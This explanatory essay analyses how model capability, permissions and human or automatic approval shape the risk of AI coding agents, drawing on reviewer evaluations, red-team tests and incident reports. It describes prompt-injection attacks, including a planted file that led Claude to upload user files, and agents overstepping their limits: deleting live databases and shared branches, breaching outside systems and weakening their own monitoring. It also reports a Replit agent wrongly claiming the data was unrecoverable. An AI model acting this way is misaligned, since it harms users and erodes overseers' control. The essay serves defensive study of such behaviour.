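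In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered an action that drastic. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

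OpenAI's Codex lets an agent act freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent approves or refuses each request to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of invented overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of invented prompt-injection attacks in three categories. It also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks what users would allow, but some of the requests it approved may have been harmful, since users approve harmful requests too.

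### Tests by outsiders

Developers wrote or collected the cases in most of these tests, so outside tests are a useful check. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that inserted harmful actions into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the updated reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

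Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic had worked on part of that material, so the 7 per cent may slightly understate the true rate. If the miss rate for the unseen attacks also started at 12 per cent, the changes that Apollo measured would bring it to just under 8 per cent. Anthropic points out that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so these figures don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work.

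Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic reviewer in Codex, attacks succeeded in 5.83 per cent of attempts. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded in only 0.09 per cent of attempts even with no reviewer, so almost all of their resistance came from the models themselves. The test therefore gives little evidence of how many injected instructions auto mode would block if an agent tried to follow them.

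The Codex results are more informative about reviewers. With full access and no reviewer, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time, so the reviewer and the sandbox together stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The zero success rate is uncertain because ten runs of one scenario are much alike, and 72 scenarios without a success are consistent with a true rate of up to 4 per cent. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, so an attacker who could practise against the current one might do better.

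The worst results come from requests that leave the limits of the task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, introduced 128 such requests. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused them to test Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. One request was to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so.

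During these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the answer key's limits, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of the authorised actions. Statistically, none of the three was detectably more likely to block a forbidden action than an authorised one.

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, first with the original requests and then with a sentence added to state the limits.

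| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's first figure differs from 13 in 24 because the reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On the same 24 actions, it made 13, 10 and 16 errors on three occasions.)

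In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule that the action broke. It seems harsh to call approval an error in those cases, because an outsider could not have known the rule. It could have been known by the user, who knows, for example, whose files the agent is about to delete. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping a person among the approvers, even though a tired user may read carelessly.

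That knowledge may be more useful before the work starts. When the three agents redid all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. Qu and colleagues found much the same when they stated what the user consented to. In the formula, a sentence from the user lowered p and raised d for any harmful proposals that remained. However, these sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and real users will forget things.

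Using a stronger reviewing model did not make up for the missing sentence. For Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model missed slightly more harmful actions than the usual one. For Claude Code, it cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because it declined to answer at the second stage every time, and the software blocks an action if it gets no answer.

More information helped once the limits were clear. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through a common review procedure, which missed 9 per cent of the forbidden actions when the limits were stated and 2 per cent when the reviewer could also read the tool outputs. For example, an instruction to cancel job 4172 doesn't show whose job it is, but an earlier tool output listing the jobs would. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its reviewer because they may contain text from attackers. It also found that the reviewer got worse at catching overeager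 actions when given both the outputs and the agent's own messages. Yang and colleagues didn't test attackers, so they haven't shown that Anthropic made the wrong choice. Apollo Research lists what a reviewer should receive as one of the questions developers still have to settle.

### Willison's case for restricting access

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that a reviewer blocking 89 per cent of dangerous commands lets 11 per cent through. This matters more for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who tried ten unrelated tricks, each with an 11 per cent chance of getting past the reviewer, would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

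Willison also doubts that any reviewer could stop an attack that looks like normal work. For example, a software package might tell the agent to run a routine setup program before its tests, and that program might steal data. The command to run it would look like thousands of harmless ones. Willison would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, Willison relayed a security researcher's report of an attack that got past auto mode in most attempts (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

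OpenAI partly agrees. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security, that testers misled it, and that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. But they found that tight limits alone push users towards switching the limits off. Anthropic similarly complains that sandboxes need new settings for each new task and stop working as soon as the agent needs the network.

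A company can use both a sandbox and a reviewer. The sandbox lowers r, the reviewer raises d, and the formula multiplies their effects. Willison's argument is strongest for agents that read text from strangers and could do their job without valuable data. It is less useful to an administrator whose agent has to work on the live database, because a harmful action there may need the same access as a useful one.

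### What "approval frequency" means when a program approves

Trębacz and colleagues use an example of 10,000 actions to illustrate how Codex is used inside OpenAI. The sandbox allows 9,280 of them without approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would wait for the user. The automatic reviewer allows 713 of those and refuses 7. The agent finds a safer route after four of the refusals, and stops and asks the user after the other three.

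| | Manual approval | Automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that wait for any decision | 720 | 720 |
| Actions that wait for a person | 720 | 3 |
| Approval frequency | 7.2% | 0.03% |

Approval frequency falls by a factor of 240, although the same number of actions wait for a decision. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". But counting the reviewer's decisions as human approvals would also be misleading, because the figure wouldn't change when the user left the room.

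It is better to record both the share of actions that wait for any decision and the share that wait for a person. The first helps determine f, and so how much harm the approvers have a chance to stop. The second measures how much of the user's time the agent takes and how often the user's own knowledge can affect the outcome.

Even with an automatic reviewer, f can be well below 1. The earlier example with six executable harmful actions assumed that the reviewer checked everything, but Claude Code's reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project folder. If a quarter of the harmful actions were such edits (an invented share), a reviewer with a catch rate of 89 per cent would stop only 67 per cent of all harmful actions, and two of the six would go ahead instead of 0.7.

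In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people did not catch more harmful actions when a model first approved some of the harmless ones. The model approved 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to one group of participants, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. That group blocked 53.9 per cent of the 7, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who had to decide on all 18. The shorter list might be expected to be easier to judge because a larger share of it was harmful, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, which would leave little to improve. The prompts also described each action in the same words for both groups and gave no reason for the model's concern. Codex's reviewer writes a reason for every refusal, so a user who reads it before answering has more information than those participants did.

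## Does changing one factor change the others?

A company can change its disk-clearing agent's model, account permissions or approval rule separately, but people often respond to one change by making others. An administrator who trusts a new model may stop reading its approval prompts, and one who has just set up a sandbox may switch the prompts off. The combined effect can be very different from what the company planned.

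### Approvals that become permissions

Approving a request gives the agent permission for one action, at the moment it tries to act. A permission rule covers a class of actions in advance. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option turns an approval into a rule with one click. Similarly, when a command in the sandbox tries to reach a new website, the user can refuse, allow the connection once, or change the settings to allow it permanently, according to *Sandboxing*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the product.

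Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a permanent rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. If these are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had made it broad. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that turns prompts off, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in that mode.

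A rule that lets an agent run any Python program without asking also lets it run one that deletes pg_xlog. The rule leaves r unchanged, because r already includes actions that run after approval, but it lowers f, because the harness no longer stops to ask. A company that measures permission by its list of rules would record the same rule as wider access, while one that counts prompts would record it as fewer approvals.

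Changing the approver can also change the rules. Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules when a user turns on auto mode and restores them when the user turns it off. Anthropic explains that many people wrote these rules for convenience while approving actions by hand, and that keeping them would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewing model.

People could in principle use rules to settle decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asked 35 of its 113 participants to set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Every private-data action in the simulated day went beyond the user's request, so "never" would not have blocked anything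 the user had requested, but 23 of the 35 still chose "ask" for private data.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Most of the rules therefore returned the decision to the participant, who often approved the action. This doesn't show that rules make people less careful, since only those who had chosen "ask" saw a prompt. The study also recruited some of the group later without random assignment, although the result was similar among the participants it had randomised at the start.

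### Sandboxes that replace prompts

A tighter limit can make some approvals unnecessary. Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but asked before letting it edit a file, run most shell commands or use the network. Anthropic then added the sandbox, and the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84 per cent in internal use.

That figure measures prompts, not harm, and it comes from staff at the company that makes the product. The sandbox also gave the agent more freedom within tighter limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the sandbox blocks the network by default and confines writing to the project folder, but lets the agent run largely without interruption inside that folder. A shell command that wipes a day's unsaved work in the project used to need approval and may now run without it.

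Permission and approval frequency can vary separately. Anthropic offers two sandbox modes with identical limits on files and websites. In one, sandboxed commands normally run without a prompt, while in the other they go through the usual approval process. A company could therefore keep the sandbox fixed and test how the prompts affect risk.

How well a sandbox restricts an agent can depend on the person who approves the agent's requests. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside it, unless an administrator has disabled this option. If a tired user approves every request, the sandbox restricts the agent much less than it is configured to.

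Limits also seem to affect how carefully people check. In the October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered survey questions about permission requests. 82.2 per cent said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3 per cent when the access was clearly bounded. Three of the 18 people interviewed said they pay less attention in such an environment. This is sensible if the sandbox holds, but it means a company that improves its sandbox may also lead its approvers to catch a smaller share of harmful requests.

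These answers are self-reported and may be flattering. In the same survey, 70.1 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The groups and situations differ, but a gap this large is a reason to trust the survey more on what people notice than on how carefully they read the requests.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to remove limits altogether. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the prompts off, said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks.

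### Approval, experience and skill

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how much freedom users give their agents. It analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, and uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent works without human direction and oversight. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

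Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The product then asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users discovering the setting. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

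Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may bring more of the complex work. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats both percentages as upper limits.

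None of these figures directly measures the effect of a more skilled model. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, better software around the models, or more practice among the staff could explain both changes.

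Anthropic goes further and claims that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It argues that the longest turns have lengthened too smoothly for better models to be the only cause, since that should have produced a jump at each release. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate of a 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, far longer than almost any turn in practice.

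The smooth rise is weak evidence, because users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, and that delay would smooth out any jump. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic warns that the time horizon isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn, since it measures a human expert's working time, not the agent's.

Failure also has no consequences in METR's tests, whereas an administrator with a live database has good reason to keep an agent's autonomy well below the measured time horizon. Ordinary caution may therefore explain some of the unused autonomy, but the study doesn't show how much.

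Users seem to trust an agent more after it performs well. Salerno and colleagues found that 31.8 per cent of practitioners oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Research on complacency predicts the same effect. A better model could therefore lower d as well as p, because its users would see fewer mistakes and look for them less carefully.

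The model also affects how often a person gets to decide, even if the approval rule stays the same. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 per cent of the times it stopped itself, it did so to seek approval or confirmation. A company that switched to a model that asks less often would lose some of these checks.

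Approval frequency can also change with no change in skill. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its personal and team plans. Users who had not chosen another setting were then asked to approve far fewer actions, although the models were the same. Fewer prompts may also mean that the agent does more work, which would raise N. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25 per cent more code changes, though the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

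Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people approve fewer of an agent's actions, oversight shifts to permissions, activity records, stopping points and ways to undo damage. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they read, 40 clearly described tools and 37 clearly described activity records. Only 6 made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only 2 made clear how to recover from an error. Agents may have controls that these documents leave out, but an outsider often can't tell what has replaced the missing approvals.

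### What a better model can do with the same access

As an agent becomes more skilled, it can do more harm with the same access. Anthropic gives an example from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. The agent's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product doesn't work without them. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could add a file to the user's folder, with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account inside the file. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of permitted destinations.

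An agent that couldn't have carried out those steps would have been harmless with the same settings. Anthropic now thinks of permitting a site as permitting everything the agent can do through it. It fixed this case with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own key. It adds that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". GPT-6.2 Astra found such a route in AISI's practice network.

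Companies also expand or restrict an agent's access in response to its skill. Anthropic began routinely giving Claude access that could take down an internal service, which it would have refused twelve months earlier. But it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the damage the model might do. A survey of deployments could therefore find that stronger models have more access or less, depending on whether companies were responding mainly to usefulness or to danger.

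Restricting an agent's access can also lead to its wider use. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. Each agent would be safer, but more agents would be reading customer records.

Skill and access are hard even to measure separately. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a model acts only through the software around it, which determines what it can see, which tools it can call and what it remembers. If so, a test of a model's skill is partly a test of the tools it was given. Testing two models with the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold when the models are deployed with different tools.

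Keeping permission constant can be difficult because two sets of permissions can differ without either being wider. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that several different minimal sets can each be enough for the same task. The disk-clearing agent, for example, could have the right to delete files in the log folder or the right to run a log-cleaning service. Scales that rank permissions tend to hide such differences. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (the addresses through which programs request data or actions) and one that reaches 355. A company whose new model works through a different service may therefore wrongly assume that access is unchanged because the score is the same.

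### Experiments that vary more than one factor

Researchers could settle many of these questions with experiments in which they set the factors instead of letting users choose. No published experiment seems to vary capability, permission and approval together, and the closest ones vary one or two.

| Experiment | Model | Permission | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Five models | Unsafe action executable or not | No approver |
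| *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* | Same model in each comparison | Tools or text only | No approver |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Scripted agent | Standing rules or none | Person, or model then person |
| Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests | Several models | Partly tied to approval mode | Automatic reviewer or none |

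Experiments comparing models suggest that the same change in permission or approval affects different models very differently. Ying and colleagues found that when the agent's instructions no longer included their limits, making an unsafe action executable raised the violation rate from zero to about 38 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash and about 83 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. Removing that action would therefore prevent more than twice as many violations with MiniMax-M2.7 as with GLM-5.3-Flash.

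The effect of stated limits also depends on the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gave five models a tool that deletes all files, and varied the instructions and whether the prompt was fixed or novel. With the fixed prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 96 per cent of runs under permissive instructions and 40.5 per cent under restrictive ones. With novel prompts, it never used the tool under either set of instructions. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever used the tool, so stricter instructions could do little to reduce its use.

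In Trajectory Labs' tests, switching on a reviewer prevented many attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without one. In Codex, switching on the reviewer also added a sandbox, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval.

Comparing different models also compares their propensities, so a cleaner test might use one model with its reasoning step on and off, as Zhou and colleagues did, and combine that with two levels of access and two approval rules, for eight combinations in all. This would be fairly easy to run with an automatic reviewer, as Ying and colleagues managed 1,200 runs. Human approvers would be needed in large numbers, because harmful requests have to stay rare for them to behave naturally. If each of the four combinations with a human approver needed as many testers as Anthropic's study, the experiment would take more than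 4,200 people.

### Linked settings as separate causes

Settings can be correlated and still be separate causes. Heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke, but drinking and smoking do different kinds of damage, and a person can give up one without the other. Similarly, a company can keep Claude Code's sandbox and remove the prompts, or the reverse. So the links between the three factors don't by themselves seem to make it wrong to treat them as separate.

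Because the factors are linked, it is risky to infer causes from ordinary deployments. Suppose companies with strong sandboxes switch off approval prompts, while companies without sandboxes keep them. The companies with fewer prompts would then suffer less harm, and a careless analyst would conclude that prompts are dangerous. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions has the same problem, because users chose their own approval mode.

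They also make it risky to predict the effect of a change without asking how people will respond. In the earlier example, six harmful actions are executable. Suppose the company adds a sandbox that reduces this to three, and its staff then feel safe enough to stop reviewing the agent's actions. The table shows how many harmful actions go ahead.

| Approver | Before the sandbox | Sandbox added, approver kept | Sandbox added, approver dropped |
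|---|---|---|---|
| Tired person | 5.7 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Automatic reviewer | 0.7 | 0.33 | 3 |

Removing the tired person makes little difference because that person caught so few harmful actions. Removing the automatic reviewer and relying on the sandbox leads to more than four times as much harm as keeping the reviewer without a sandbox. To make up for losing the reviewer, the sandbox would have to block 89 per cent of the harmful actions the agent could previously carry out, assuming the rest are no more severe.

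The reply is weakest for capability, because no setting changes only a model's skill. A new model also differs in its propensities and in how often it stops for help, and its users may trust it more or less. A company could learn more by measuring what the new model does for a few weeks under the old access and approval rules, then letting staff adjust the rules and measuring again.

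## Which factor failed in known incidents?

Few companies will experiment on their own agents, so past incidents are the obvious place to look for the factor that matters most. One way to examine an incident is to imagine changing only one factor and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. Here the possible changes are a less capable model, narrower permissions, and a person who has to approve the harmful step.

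Some cut in permissions would have prevented each incident on record, because an agent can only take actions that its permissions allow. When judging whether permissions failed, it is more useful to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had only the permissions its task needed.

Approval counts here as preventing the harm only if the person would probably have refused, because people don't always refuse unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about 76 per cent of unsafe requests when the prompt explained the combined effect.

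### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr says the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and erased 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

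Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to rule out any change to live systems. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still carry out the deletion even though it was unauthorised.

Permission is the easiest factor to judge. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. An agent meant only to develop the app could therefore change live records, which development doesn't require. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default. SaaStr thinks this would have prevented the deletion entirely, which seems right. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture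 following live database deletion*, developers now have to move changes into production by hand, so the new limit also restores a human decision before changes go live.

A less capable model would probably have done the same damage, since deleting a database takes little skill. A more capable one might have looked into why the queries came back empty. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data, which nearly prevented the recovery. That mistake may not have come from a lack of skill, since TechTarget quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

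The agent didn't ask for confirmation. If it had asked in plain words whether to delete the production database, Lemkin would surely have refused during a freeze. He might not have refused if the prompt had shown only a database command and had come after 100 hours of work and perhaps hundreds of other prompts.

The damage was limited because a backup existed. Heise adds that it was a demo app, although the data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Another founder, lifeof_jer, describes a worse case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, sent a single request to a company's hosting provider that deleted the production database and the backups stored with it. This seems to be the incident that Chandler reported. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for somebody watching a log to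 step in, so only a check before the request could have helped. The two deletions needed about the same skill, and much of the difference in severity came from where the backups were.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

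Any current model can write that command, so a less capable one would have made no difference. Narrower permissions would have prevented the harm if the user meant local branches, because cleaning those up requires no rights over the server. If the user wanted some of the shared branches deleted, the agent needed permission to delete branches on the server, and any limit on that permission would have had to specify which ones, which the user hadn't done.

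It is harder to say what an approver would have done. The user knew what the request meant, so a prompt that mentioned the shared server might have revealed the misunderstanding. But a person who has just asked an agent to clear out old branches expects a delete command, and may approve it for that reason. Anthropic doesn't say whether the user saw a prompt, so the user may even have approved the harmful step.

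In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Uploading a token also takes little skill. If the job on the cluster had to fetch code from GitHub, it needed a token, but one with fewer rights than the engineer's might have been enough.

Capability matters more in an example where an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. A weaker model might have stopped at the error.

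Anthropic attributes the deleted branches, the uploaded token and an attempt to change the structure of a production database to *overeagerness*. It uses the term for an agent that understood the goal but went further than the user would have approved, as distinct from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. Overeagerness is a propensity, so Anthropic does not attribute these incidents to capability, permission or approval frequency.

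It can be hard to tell whether an agent overstepped or made a mistake. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It may have been too eager to act without asking, or it may have been mistaken about whose job it was.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The direct harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a public-facing portal with aggregate data about health spending. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,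 Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". But three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

A less capable model might have failed to reach the non-public files if the portal protected them well, but a badly configured website can expose files to almost anyone who looks.

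OpenAI could limit which websites its agent reached, and the Australian government could limit which files the portal gave out. Either limit on permissions could have prevented the breach if it held. Whether OpenAI's limit would have passed the stricter test depends on the agent's task, since an agent researching public statistics needs access to websites like the portal. To stop the breach, an approver would have had to realise that the files weren't meant to be public, and a web address often doesn't show that.

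The nearest thing to a person approving a harmful step was in another breach, when OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was running a benchmark of the models' maximum hacking ability at the time, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical account of the events before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the people on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and other cases of agents accessing the internet without permission.

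The staff decided whether a whole evaluation should continue, and did not approve a specific request to enter Hugging Face. Refusing would therefore have interrupted far more work than blocking one command. Stopping the evaluation might have prevented the breach, although a later run could have led to the same result.

Skill was probably necessary for this breach, because the test was designed to bring out the most advanced hacking the models could do. Access was probably necessary too. The agents could reach the internet, although OpenAI had not authorised them to use it in the instances its team observed. The two factors are hard to separate here, because an enforced limit would have had to withstand models that were unusually good at getting round limits.

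OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. As with the deleted branches, the agents did more than anyone had authorised. Narrower permissions would probably have prevented this, because few tasks require an agent to change the software that monitors it. It is less clear whether a weaker model would have behaved differently, or whether an approver would have recognised the change as harmful.

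### The answers side by side

The table shows whether each change would probably have prevented the harm. "Unsettled" means the answer depends on facts that the public accounts do not establish.

| Incident | Less capable model | Permissions no wider than the task needed | A person approving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a production database | Probably not | Yes | Probably, if the prompt named the database |
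| Agent deletes branches on a shared server | No | Yes, if the user meant local branches | Unsettled |
| Agent uploads an engineer's token | Probably not | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Probably | Probably, if the limit held | No; staff let the evaluation continue |
| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | Unsettled | Probably | Unsettled |

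Narrower permissions would have helped most often, even under the stricter test. Lower capability would have helped mainly with break-ins, which fits the earlier distinction between everyday damage and harm that only a skilled agent can do. The effect of more frequent approval is the hardest to settle, largely because it depends on what a prompt would have shown and how many others the person had already answered. A company usually knows afterwards which rights an agent had, but it can only guess how carefully someone would have read a prompt that never appeared.

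These are only six incidents, all of which somebody chose to publicise. The Replit and Anthropic cases also involve coding agents with access to valuable systems, which are not typical of everything companies use agents for.

### OWASP's incident data

OWASP has a much larger collection. For the 2026 edition of its list of risks in language-model applications, it compared security practitioners' votes with incident data for the first time. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the method to the software security company ReversingLabs. The project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

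The vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one quarter. The project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they wanted a wide gap between the vote and the data to be able to move a risk up or down. If both scores use the same scale, a lead in the vote offsets a deficit three times as large in the incident data, so a 20-point lead would cancel a 60-point deficit.

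Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's ranking of LLM risks, although raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams "fight injection hard", so few clear cases reach a public database. OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to a 2026 blog post by the security company Invicti.

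The explanation is plausible, but a low incident count can't confirm it, since the count could be low whether defenders were holding the risk down or the risk was never large. Tests without added defences help to distinguish these two cases, and their results are mixed. In one replayed set of older runs, 45.7 per cent of injection attacks succeeded, so a low incident count for agents like those would suggest either good defences or few attackers. In Trajectory Labs' tests, almost no attacks succeeded against recent Claude models even with no reviewer, so some of the defence is now in the models themselves.

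The vote and the counts may also measure different things. An incident count measures the harm that remains with today's defences in place, and a further defence could prevent no more than that. This is closer to what the nuclear analysts call risk reduction worth. Practitioners who put injection first may be thinking of what would happen if they stopped defending against it, which is closer to risk achievement worth.

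Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is the risk on which votes and incidents agree most clearly. That agreement is a little less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because the voters had probably read about some of the same incidents.

OWASP ranks its three causes together, so the rise doesn't show whether permissions or approvals failed more often. Assigning each incident to just one cause would also be difficult, since the root cause is "typically one or more of" the three, according to OWASP's 2025 text.

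A model's lack of skill isn't among those causes, so it can't account for any of excessive agency's rise. Some effects of that lack of skill probably appear under misinformation, OWASP's category for false output that people or programs rely on. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. OWASP's reason, as quoted by Invicti, is that when a confident answer drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". An agent that deleted pg_xlog because it mistook the folder for old logs would fit that description and excessive agency equally well.

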